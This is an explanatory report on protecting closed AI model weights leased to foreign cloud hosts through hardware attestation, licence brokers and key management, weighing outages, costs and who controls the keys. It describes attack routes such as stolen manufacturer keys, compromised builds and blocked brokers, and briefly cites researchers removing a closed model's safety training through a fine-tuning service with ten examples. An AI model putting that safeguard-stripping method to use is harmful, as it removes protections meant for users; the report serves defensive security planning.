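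A check on every request is more fragile. On 27 February 2026, a configuration change disrupted a safety filtering service that all of Google's Gemini models depend on. Google Cloud reported that error rates rose for every Gemini model on its Vertex AI platform for 1 hour and 58 minutes. A developer whose serving program needed the broker's permission before each answer would expose users to this kind of failure.

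An expired certificate can cause an outage. The launch exchange relies on certificates for the broker, the company's servers and the chips, and on a licence that lasts 90 days. Each stops working on its expiry date unless someone replaces it. Lucidworks' *SaaS Platform User Interface and Signals Beacon Disruption* (2026) describes how a software company missed a certificate's expiry date. On 27 June, 30 days before the certificate expired, a monitoring test raised an alert, but nobody acted on it. From 1 July, alerts stopped reaching the incident team, and nothing monitored the alert system itself. Staff replaced the certificate without difficulty once they knew it had expired.

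The organisation that issues certificates can also fail. In April 2026, an outage at an outside certificate supplier kept Cisco from adding new customers to its Secure Access service, though existing customers saw no disruption (Cisco, 2026). A similar outage would keep the national cloud company from bringing a new server into service, but its other servers would keep running until their certificates expired.

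### When should a server fail closed?

After the 2025 outage, Google promised to split up Service Control so that it "fails open", meaning it could still serve requests when one of its checks failed. Failing open is sensible for quotas, where the worst likely result is that some customers exceed their allowance for an hour, but it would be a poor rule for releasing the key to a model's weights.

Because the model is encrypted, a server can't start it without the key. The broker could fail open by releasing the key while the attestation verifier is down, but an attacker could then skip the hardware check by knocking the verifier offline, so launches should always fail closed. That leaves the developer to choose between failing open and failing closed only for servers that are already running the model when their lease expires and the broker doesn't respond. If the broker does respond and reports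 that the developer has revoked the licence, the server should stop under either policy.

One way to choose is to compare expected losses. Let p be the chance that the broker's silence is an attempt to escape revocation and not an ordinary outage. Failing open is the cheaper choice if

```
p × harm from misuse  <  (1 − p) × harm from interruption
```

Suppose a hospital uses an ordinary model to summarise patient records. With invented figures, let p be 1%, the cost of a day without the model be $100,000 in delays and errors, and the harm from a day of unauthorised use be $1 million. Failing open then has an expected cost of $10,000 a day, compared with $99,000 for failing closed. Open-weight models can probably do the same work, so a revoked company would gain little from a few extra days, and the developer could let the server continue for a week.

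Now suppose a model finds and exploits software flaws better than any model available for download, and a day of unauthorised use could do $1 billion of harm. Failing open would then have an expected cost of $10 million, so the server should have a short lease and delete the weights when the lease ends.

The calculation is only a rough guide, because p depends on the rule. A dishonest company that knows its servers fail open has a reason to cut the connection itself. If the servers fail closed and a ministry uses the high-risk model to defend its networks, an attacker could block the link to the broker and wait for the model to shut down. The design can't prevent this. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* states that confidential computing does not defend against denial of service, and Cohere's *Security Model* notes that whoever operates the infrastructure can stop the protected environment.

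Each licence covers one model, so the same company could have a seven-day lease for the hospital's model and a one-hour lease for the other. The hospital and the ministry should also each have a fallback, such as a smaller open-weight model on their own machines. They would have to maintain and test this second system, and it would be less capable.

### The broker and the people who edit its rules

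An intruder with administrator access can rewrite the broker's rules and bypass both checks. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a mistake in the rules can also expose the weights, for example by letting the broker accept requests from outside the protected program.

The intruder also needs the encrypted weights, but the design already assumes that thieves can copy those. If the developer hosts a model with ten companies through one broker, the intruder can copy them from whichever company's storage is easiest to reach. But the alternative is to give all ten companies the unencrypted weights. The broker adds a weakness only compared with keeping the model on the developer's own servers.

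Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the key service to track down illicit decryption. The broker should send its log somewhere its administrators can't edit it. This takes little effort, but somebody has to read the log, and they will discover a theft only after the key has been taken.

An intruder could also do harm without stealing anything, by deleting the broker's wrapping keys. Running servers could keep their weights as long as their leases were renewed, but no server could restart. The developer would have to encrypt the weights again and send about a terabyte to each host. A backup of the wrapping keys would avoid this, but the backup would need guarding too.

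### A stolen manufacturer's key

TEE.fail extracted signing keys from individual processors. The manufacturer's own certificate-signing key would be far more useful to a thief, who could use it to certify chips that don't exist. Every verifier that trusts the manufacturer would accept them, whichever developer's model it protects.

A list of enrolled chips is a good remedy if it records each chip's public key and not just its serial number, since the thief could put an enrolled serial number on a certificate for his own key. But keeping the list current takes work, and the list makes it harder to replace a broken server quickly.

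Recovering from such a theft would cause an outage. Verifiers would have to stop trusting the old root certificate, and they would then refuse genuine chips until the manufacturer issued new certificates. Even routine certificate changes can cause trouble. In March 2026, some customers of Delinea, which manages access to sensitive systems, had difficulty logging in. Delinea pointed them to new root certificates from its supplier in *Privileged Access Service/ Cloud Suite* (2026), and closed the incident almost a day after opening it. Verifiers could temporarily trust both the old and new roots, which is fine for a planned change, but after a theft they would still accept anything signed with the stolen key.

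### A compromised software build

The serving program handles the unencrypted weights, so an attacker who adds a few lines to it doesn't need to defeat either check. If he adds them before the developer computes the approved measurement, every server running the altered program will pass attestation.

An attacker can compromise the program well before the final build. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 conference talk which showed that tools for building protected programs were downloaded over an unencrypted web connection, so someone on the network could have replaced them with malware. The program also contains third-party code, such as a language interpreter and machine-learning libraries, and a fault in any of it can expose the weights.

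Reproducible builds help protect against a single dishonest builder or infected machine, but only if every step is reproducible, including the packaging of the finished program. They don't help if both sides use the same poisoned compiler or library, because the two builds will match even though both are compromised. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore advise using as little outside software as possible and auditing what remains. This slows maintenance, because each urgent fix to a library requires an audit, two builds and a new approved measurement, and the known flaw stays in use until then.

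In Cohere's commercial service, the same build pipeline produces the system image and registers its fingerprints. The pipeline is open source, so outsiders can audit it, but an intruder who controlled it could presumably both alter the program and approve the change. Having a separate team register the fingerprints would prevent that, but releases could be delayed when that team is unavailable.

### Old versions with known flaws

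If someone finds a serious flaw in a program, the broker should stop accepting that program's measurement. Otherwise, an attacker can start the flawed version. But rejecting the measurement also stops legitimate servers that haven't updated yet.

Suppose the developer learns of a flaw on Monday at 9:00 and the company can't install the fix everywhere until Thursday. If the broker rejects the old version immediately, every server on a 24-hour lease will stop by Tuesday at 9:00. If the broker keeps accepting the old version, an attacker has three days to exploit the flaw.

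The developer could instead refuse all new launches of the old version and let running servers renew until Thursday. That would prevent an attacker from starting a new copy under his control. A user could still exploit the flaw on a running server, and the company couldn't restart any server that crashed before the fix was ready.

Removing old versions also conflicts with the standard way of ending an outage, which is to go back to the previous version. Google ended the Gemini disruption by restoring the previous configuration and adding capacity. If an update breaks the national cloud company's servers, its engineers will want to restore the previous version, but they can't if the broker no longer accepts it. The developer should therefore record why it retired each version. If it replaced a version only to gain speed, it could keep the old one available for a week or two, but it should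 never accept a version with a flaw that exposes the weights. Someone has to judge correctly which versions are safe to keep, often before anyone fully understands the flaw.

### Sagan on redundancy

Adding safeguards against all these failures can create new ones. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, people called for more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan warned that extra security can backfire and gave three reasons why.

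The first is common failure. An aircraft with more engines is less likely to lose all its power, but more likely to have an engine catch fire and destroy the plane. Similarly, each additional guard could be working for the terrorists.

Sagan's second reason is that people neglect a duty when they think someone else is doing it. *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle* (Carroll, 2004) describes two pilots who had to identify some helicopters. The second pilot couldn't see them clearly and reported only that there were two, and each pilot assumed that the other had identified them correctly. In the launch exchange, the developer's staff might assume that the company's signing service had confirmed a planned restart, while the company assumed that the broker would catch anything unusual. *Redundancy and Reliability* shows in a formal model that, because of this kind of free-riding,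 adding redundancy can make a system less reliable even when money is no constraint.

Finally, people may take greater risks because they feel protected. This one is easy to underestimate for the two checks. Suppose that, without a hardware check, each host has a 2% chance per year of leaking the weights, and that the check halves it to 1%. A developer that would have trusted three hosts without the check might now approve ten:

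```
three hosts, no hardware check:   1 − 0.98³  = 5.9% a year
ten hosts, with hardware check:   1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6% a year
```

The chance of a leak goes up even though the check works as promised. That could be a reasonable trade, since seven more countries get the model, but the developer should know it is accepting the added risk.

In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, one of several replies to Sagan, Bunn (2004) pointed out that Sagan had warned about adding guards but had not shown that sites should stop. Whether they should depends heavily on how strong Sagan's effects are, and nobody had published measurements of that. In one of Sagan's illustrations, a lone guard is 75% effective and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless. Bunn changed the loss to 15% of the remaining effectiveness. Each of the six guards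 is then still about 33% effective, and together they do much better than Sagan's force does at any size.

Bunn also argued that having more guards can improve security, because a larger force has enough people for a two-person rule and one traitor among twenty guards does less damage than one among five. But he warned that sites that hire in a hurry may check backgrounds less carefully, a problem Sagan hadn't mentioned. A developer that suddenly needed inspectors in ten countries could make the same mistake.

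Other replies went further. In Ghaffarzadegan's summary, Yellman thought Sagan had overemphasised the dangers, and Apostolakis doubted that extra guards count as redundancy at all, because a guard can't necessarily perform the whole function alone. In Ghaffarzadegan's own simulation, common failure made the system backfire, and neglected duties made this worse. Greater risk-taking didn't cause a backfire by itself but left the system more exposed to common failure. However, Ghaffarzadegan assumed that managers' capacity to supervise guards stayed fixed as the force grew, which almost guarantees that infiltration becomes more likely.

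Apostolakis's objection seems right about the two checks, since neither duplicates the other. Sagan's warning applies more directly to duplicates a developer might add later, such as extra brokers, verifiers and key holders.

### Extra brokers and split keys

A second broker protects against outages and gives an attacker a second target. Splitting the key between two holders has the opposite effect. The table assumes that each broker or holder is available 99.9% of the time, has a 1% chance per year of falling to an attacker, and fails independently of the others. (The 1% is invented.)

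| Arrangement | Time per year when no server can get the key | Chance per year that an attacker can get the key |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One broker | 8.8 hours | 1% |
| Two brokers, either of which can release the key | 32 seconds | 2% |
| Two key holders, both needed | 17.5 hours | 0.01% |
| Three key holders, any two needed | 95 seconds | 0.03% |

Splitting the key among three holders seems best in theory. It requires a secret-sharing method in which any two of the three shares recover the key, and the developer must find three organisations that both it and the company trust. It also triples the work and creates three places where a licence or a measurement can be out of date.

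Those figures depend heavily on the independence assumption. On 20 October 2026, a cable fault cut the power to a Google data centre in the UK. The site had duplicate power paths, backup generators, and an active and a standby controller to start them. Both controllers ran identical logic and read the same sensors. One supply line was disconnected for repairs, but the controllers detected voltage on its far side, so they treated the building as powered and did not start the generators. The batteries then ran out. Google Cloud reported that the disruption lasted 6 hours and 8 minutes. Customers in neighbouring zones also had trouble, partly because so much work moved there at once.

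A bad licence entry would be as likely to crash two brokers with the same software and rules as to crash one. The developer could run different software on each broker, which is expensive, or send each rule change to one broker first and wait before sending it to the other. Google has promised to roll out its own policy changes gradually for this reason. But a revocation has to reach every broker quickly, or the company can ask one that hasn't received it. The developer could let only the withdrawal of a single licence, chip or measurement skip the wait, but an intruder or a careless administrator could then use that fast route to cut off a legitimate host.

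### Several verifiers

The broker could also consult more than one attestation verifier. If approval from either is enough, the server can start when one is down, but an attacker has to deceive only the weaker one. Requiring both means an attacker has to deceive both, but the server can't start when either is down, so their downtime adds up. Either way, their reference values have to stay the same, or a legitimate update will pass one verifier and fail the other.

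A second verifier may not be independent of the first. Intel's service relies on NVIDIA's for the GPU evidence, so both stop when NVIDIA's does. A second verifier that relies on the same manufacturer's certificates also wouldn't help if someone stole the manufacturer's key. Cohere offers a narrower safeguard, an optional Intel service that lets customers verify the attestation service itself. That seems a better use of effort than adding a second verifier with the same weaknesses.

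### Emergency access

For the hospital, the developer could issue an emergency extension in advance, a signed file that lets servers already running the approved program continue for another 72 hours. Two officers of the company would have to sign each file before the serving program accepted it, and each file would work only once.

This extension has to work without the broker, so the developer can't cancel it in time. With a 24-hour lease, the longest revocation delay grows from 24 hours to 96. A dishonest company could also block the broker to justify using the file. The developer shouldn't issue such a file for the high-risk model.

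The emergency route must not depend on whatever has failed. During the UK power cut, staff tried to switch the site to another supply remotely, but the request went through the same controllers, which rejected it because they still registered the power as on. Alerts also need a separate route. Google took about an hour to post its first notice in June 2025 because the outage had taken down the system that publishes them. The national cloud company and the developer should at least have each other's telephone numbers on paper.

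If the emergency route is missing or too slow, the company's engineers have a reason to make their own, perhaps by keeping an old server running permanently so that it never needs a new key. An approved, logged exception is safer than such a workaround.

### Rehearsed revocation

A developer may not need to revoke a host's licence for years, and unused procedures tend to fail. The code that brought down Google's cloud had been in place for two weeks before it first ran. After the UK power cut, Google rewrote its emergency procedure and had the site's staff practise it twice per shift.

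A revocation drill could start with one server that carries no hospital traffic. The developer withdraws the server's licence without warning and measures how long the server takes to stop. It then tries to restart the server with the old licence, a retired program version and an expired certificate, and confirms that the broker refuses each. In another test, the developer could first block the server's connection, as a dishonest company would, to confirm that the program deletes the weights when the lease runs out.

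Bunn similarly recommended testing guards with mock attacks, designed by people outside the guard force, to collect the data that his exchange with Sagan lacked. He acknowledged that such exercises are never fully realistic because the guards know they are being tested. A drill of the two checks on one spare server also wouldn't show what happens when eight servers stop and restart together. Testing that would interrupt the hospitals' service, so the developer and the company would have to agree on how often such interruptions are acceptable.

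## What do the checks cost to run, and who gains control through them?

The hardware protection lowers a large model's output by a few percent on a well-configured server, but the loss can exceed a third on a badly configured one. The deployer check runs only when a server starts or renews its lease, so it doesn't slow answers, but it needs staff and inspections that no benchmark measures. Together, the checks also let whoever controls the key stop a whole country's service.

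### Measured slowdowns

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran each workload twice on one server with Intel processors and eight B200 GPUs, changing only whether the protection was on. Chrapek and colleagues had tested an older GPU and processors without GPUs in 2025, and NVIDIA has published its own figures for the B300. The table gives the loss of throughput (the number of tokens a server produces per second).

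| Source | Hardware | Model and load | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asad and Grunseid, tuned software | Four B200s | 229 billion parameters; 32 requests at once, 1,024 tokens in, 2,048 out | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid, tuned software | Eight B200s | The same | 2.8–3.6% |
| Asad and Grunseid, standard software | One B200 | 8 billion parameters; 16 to 64 requests at once | 34–39% |
| NVIDIA, vendor's figures | B300 server | 397 billion parameters; 4 to 256 requests, 1,024 tokens in and out | 2.0–7.5% |
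| NVIDIA, vendor's figures | B300 server | The same, with 8,192 tokens in | 1.0–3.6% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100 | 7 billion parameters; various loads | 4–8% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | One Intel processor, no GPU | 7 billion parameters; various loads | Mostly under 10% |

NVIDIA advertises "up to 98%" of the performance without protection, but its own results range from 92.5% to 99%. When Chrapek and colleagues spread a model across two Intel processors, the overhead rose to 12–24%, partly because the processors encrypt everything they send each other.

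None of these sources is fully disinterested. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which presumably gains if the technology appears to add little overhead, and Intel supplied hardware to Chrapek and colleagues. Still, they all reported some large losses or explained where losses come from. The national cloud company's model has a trillion parameters and needs most of an eight-GPU server. The figure of about 3% is therefore the closest guide, although it comes from a model less than a quarter of that size.

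### What drives the overhead

The protection hardly slows the arithmetic, because the GPU works on decrypted data. It does slow communication between the CPU and the GPU, and between GPUs.

Each command from the CPU to a B200 took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it, about 12 microseconds more. A model writes in steps, and each step adds a token to every answer in progress. With a 9-billion-parameter model, standard serving software sent about 185 commands per step:

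```
extra time:        185 × 12 µs = about 2.2 ms
unprotected step:  4.5 ms
protected step:    6.8 ms
```

The measured delay almost exactly matches the predicted one, and it cut output by a third. One remedy is to record a sequence of commands once and let the GPU replay it without waiting for the CPU. In a simplified test, this reduced the extra time per step from 141% to 4%. A second remedy stops the GPU from waiting while the CPU collects each new token. With both in place, another model on a single GPU ran less than 1% slower in most tests.

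Software can't remove the cost of encrypting traffic between GPUs. Asad and Grunseid found that encryption lowered the speed of these links by about 10–18%, and that short messages took four times as long. The GPUs exchange the most data while they read a prompt, so the overhead is largest when users want short answers. With 1,024-token prompts, the loss was 14.4% for 256-token answers and 1.1% for 2,048-token answers. (These were single runs, which can be off by about two percentage points.)

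A hospital that turns long records into short summaries is therefore expensive to serve, but the expense also depends on how the company divides the model across GPUs. In tests with 32,000-token prompts and 256-token answers, a model whose layers were partly split across GPUs lost 14.5%, while a different model, divided in a way that needed less traffic between GPUs, lost 1.9%.

Loading the weights takes longer too. Transfers from CPU to GPU ran at 3.5 GB per second instead of 51.6. If eight GPUs each load an eighth of a terabyte at the same time, loading takes 36 seconds instead of about two and a half, which hardly matters for a server that restarts once a month. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure how long attestation or starting the protected virtual machine takes.

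The slowdown could be much greater for a model too large for one server. The protection stops GPUs in different servers from exchanging data directly, so the data has to pass through both servers' CPUs. Chrapek and colleagues cite a measurement of 3 GB per second for such traffic on protected H100s, compared with 40 GB per second without protection.

### Costs that benchmarks leave out

A company with 64 GPUs would need about two more to make up for a 3% loss, about five more for a 7.5% loss, and about 34 more for a 35% loss. Those GPUs have become expensive. NVIDIA's interim chief executive said in November 2026 that rents for the B300 had risen more than 60% since its introduction, and that some customers renewing leases on older Hopper chips had agreed to pay double, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). However, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia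 debuts new AI models at GTC Washington, including Nemotron 4 Super* reports that rents were falling in some Eastern countries.

A company using chips that don't support this protection, such as NVIDIA's A100, would have to replace them. Developers also use several families of chips, as the newsletter writer elsiejang1 points out in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, and each has its own security design. Every family a developer approves needs its own verification code and reference values, and the weights are only as safe as the weakest approved family.

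The tuning described above adds to the work of approval. In June 2026, one of the most important fixes was not yet standard in released serving software. A company that wanted the 3% figure rather than the 35% one would have had to modify its program, and the developer would have had to review the change and approve a new measurement. As an invented example, if the two sides spent a combined eight working days on each update and released two updates a month, the work would take 192 days a year, nearly a full-time job. The work is about the same for 64 GPUs as for 6,400, so the burden is proportionally greater for small hosts.

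Faults also take longer to diagnose. The protection disables detailed GPU timing and profiling because those tools could leak secrets. Asad and Grunseid had to switch on a debugging mode to trace individual commands. A key broker should refuse a server in that mode, so the company's engineers would have to reproduce a fault on a test machine without the real weights.

Someone also has to inspect the buildings, enrol the chips and review the company's ownership. No public source gives the price of this work for a frontier model. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the policy research institute IAPS, argues that building security into a data centre from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later. The national cloud company would therefore do better to plan for inspections before it builds its next site.

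### Services on offer in late 2026

Several companies already offer closed models on hardware with this protection. Their published descriptions cover the hardware check in varying detail:

| Service | Model | Published protection or checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model Vault Encrypted | Cohere's own models | The customer's software checks an attestation of the CPU, GPU and serving program before it sends a prompt |
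| Google Distributed Cloud | Google's Gemini, on customers' premises | Confidential computing on CPUs and GPUs, audit logs and access controls |
| Dell AI Factory | SpaceXAI's proprietary models, on customers' premises | Protection of weights and customer data in use on Blackwell GPUs |
| Deepgram with Fortanix | Deepgram's voice models, on customers' premises | Encryption of weights and audio while the model runs |

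Cohere designed its service mainly to hide customers' prompts from the cloud company and from itself. Cohere owns the model and runs the service, so there is no outside deployer to check.

Google's service is closer to the running case. TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* called Gemini the first closed frontier model available for customers' own premises, and noted that Anthropic and OpenAI didn't offer this at the time. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the service included Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro by August 2025. Neither that report nor NVIDIA's announcement describes a signed licence that the customer must present.

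The Dell and Deepgram entries come from NVIDIA's list of customers, which doesn't give the conditions a machine must meet to get the key. Fortanix (2025) announced a platform that runs on customers' premises, combines the attestations of several components, and releases keys through a hardware security module, a device built to protect keys. As with Fortanix's later plugins, the announcement doesn't mention a check on the company running the model.

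In October 2026 NVIDIA introduced Confidential Bare Metal, which lets developers run a protected model on a whole rented server and manage the software themselves. Cohere plans to add it to Model Vault, and Google is extending support to one of its largest server types, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). CoreWeave, Microsoft Azure, Nebius and Nscale also support NVIDIA's confidential computing, but a provider that rents out suitable machines doesn't necessarily host a particular closed model.

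In Confidential Bare Metal, the developer is the deployer and the cloud company is responsible only for the machines. That removes most of the need for a deployer check, but it would also prevent the national cloud company from running the service for its own country, as it wants to do.

### RAND's secure data centres

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built facilities that could protect a trained model from the most capable states. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and controls what passes between them with data diodes, devices that let data travel in only one direction. Engineers would use formal methods to prove mathematically that the most critical components behave as specified.

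RAND says developers could build such facilities today with proven technology. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for general use.

Each restriction addresses a weakness of the two checks. Restricting physical access keeps out a technician who could install an interposer, the circuit board that defeats attestation. Keeping the software unchanged leaves fewer updates to approve, although a newly discovered flaw may go unpatched for longer.

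Limited connectivity makes it slow to smuggle out the weights, even for someone who has decrypted them. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from an AI safety research institute, observes that a cable's capacity limits how much data can leave even after someone has broken the security protocols. Suppose the company's 64 GPUs produce 50,000 tokens per second, at about four bytes each:

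```
answers:               50,000 × 4 bytes = 200 KB per second
a terabyte of weights: 1 TB ÷ 200 KB per second = about 58 days
```

A link just wide enough for the answers would take 58 days to carry the weights, and no user would receive an answer in the meantime. An ordinary data-centre connection could carry them in minutes or hours. The limit only helps if the physical restrictions stop people from carrying a disk out of the building.

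At the national cloud company, such a building would still need someone else's guards controlling the doors to protect the weights from the company itself. A narrow connection would also rule out many of the tools that hospitals attach to a model, such as web search. This setup would much better suit a ministry that uses a high-risk model to defend its networks.

### Who holds the key, and who grants the licence?

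The organisation that issues the licence decides who may serve the model, and the one that holds the key carries out that decision. The developer could do both jobs or hand either to someone else.

| Holder | What it could block | Whom it answers to | How it could abuse the power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model owner | Any host's next launch or renewal of its model | Shareholders, courts and its home government | Raise prices at renewal, or cut off a host that competes with it |
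| Deployer | Service to its own customers | Its owners, customers and government | Approve itself and ignore the licence |
| Independent body | Launches of every model it oversees | Its founders and funders | Favour those funders, or delay newcomers |
| Government | Every model, developer and host within its reach | Courts, parliament and voters, where these can restrain it | Punish critics, or put pressure on another country |

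The model owner is the obvious key holder, because it loses the most if the weights leak. But if a US developer holds the key, the US government could stop the service by ordering the developer to stop renewing the national cloud company's lease, much as it ordered Anthropic to block foreign users in June 2026. With 24-hour leases, the hospitals would lose the model within a day.

Giving the deployer sole control of the key would defeat the purpose of the checks, but the deployer still needs some protection from the model owner. NVIDIA notes that a deployer can't assume a model owner's program is harmless, since it might contain malicious code or try to break into the host. The protection that hides the weights also hides what the program does with them. In the launch exchange, the deployer can refuse to sign for a program it hasn't audited, so it can block the launch without holding the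 key.

An independent body could protect each side from the other. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) proposes regional attestation authorities under organisations such as the African Union, ASEAN or Mercosur, so that institutions in rich countries aren't the only ones judging compliance. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), international checks on AI in data centres could be possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort and install special verification hardware.

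Such a body can inspect only the data centres it knows about. A commenter on *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft plan for verification between rival states, objected that a government could work with domestic companies to hide a data centre. The draft's author agreed that this was a very important problem but treated it as outside the plan. Hidden data centres are more of a problem for finding stolen copies than for releasing keys, since a hidden data centre would not be given any keys.

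Governments have a good argument for setting minimum conditions. IAPS argues that companies will probably spend too little on security because a breach harms competitors and national security as well as the company itself. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, 2026) identifies where protecting models against the strongest attackers may eventually require government involvement. A government could require and inspect these protections without holding any keys, so the argument doesn't justify letting it decide which hospital or newspaper may use a model.

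### The case for restricting access

Advocates of restriction begin their case with the harm a stolen model could do. Irregular, a security company formerly called Pattern Labs, recommends RAND's two highest security levels for models with dangerous capabilities. Anthropic also wants to use confidential inference to show users that their data stays private, so customers can benefit from the same hardware that restricts them.

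Gomes, a Brazilian government adviser, replies that restricting the weights doesn't block a cheaper way to make a model dangerous. He cites an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, using ten examples and less than $0.20. This shows that closed weights don't guarantee a safe model. But OpenAI could screen the examples or shut the service down, and nobody can do that for a model on someone else's computer.

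The experiment shows a gap in the two-check design. If the approved serving program lets the national cloud company fine-tune the model, the company could remove the safeguards without reading the weights. The developer would have to leave fine-tuning out of the approved program or test each new version before letting the company serve it, which adds to the cost of approval.

### The case against

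Gomes argues that restriction can make AI less safe by moving its use out of sight. People who can't get a model through an approved service may turn to smuggled chips, unapproved tools or providers beyond Western regulation. He cites a US case involving at least $160 million of smuggled NVIDIA chips. He also cites a 2025 survey by the research company Gartner, in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that employees were using banned public AI tools.

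This evidence shows that people evade restrictions, but not that the restrictions increased total harm. The survey was also about employers' bans on public tools, which have little to do with access to weights. Gomes distinguishes restriction without an alternative from restriction combined with supervised access, and expects the second to keep more activity where auditors can see it. Leasing a locked model to the national cloud company is a form of supervised access, so his argument counts more against refusing the company than against checking it first.

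Supporters of open weights also say that openness prevents monopolies. The checks could favour large cloud companies, which can spread the cost of inspections and approvals over thousands of GPUs. But the checks could also increase competition between hosts, because a cautious developer with no way to protect its weights on other companies' machines might serve its model only from its own cloud. They would do little to help rival developers.

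NVIDIA has campaigned for locally run open models under the slogan "own your own intelligence". Tom's Hardware points out that the company would benefit from a shift that keeps its chips and software at the centre of the industry. NVIDIA also sells the hardware that protects closed models, so it can profit whether open or closed models prevail.

The objection about national independence is harder to answer. Gomes cites research finding that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, 30 of them with GPUs, while the United States has about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance. For most countries, an open-weight model is one of the few ways to get advanced AI that nobody abroad can switch off. A leased model keeps patient records in the country and may be more capable, but it stops working when the lease ends. Gomes's proposal would keep some outside control, because hardware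 would have to report regularly to an oversight authority. A machine that missed a report would lose some capabilities but wouldn't shut down immediately.

The developer could reduce this dependence by making it harder to end a lease than to refuse a new launch. A renewal doesn't release the key to the weights, so the serving program could accept an extension signed by any two of three parties, for example the developer, the host country's regulator and an independent body. The developer would keep its veto over launches. If it withdrew its support, the other two could keep servers running until their next restart, which might give the hospitals weeks instead of hours to switch to another model.

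However, the other two parties could also keep a dishonest or compromised host running against the developer's wishes. The developer could keep the right to suspend a host for a few days without the others' consent while they examined the developer's evidence. A US government that wanted the power to cut off foreign users might forbid the arrangement before the first server started.
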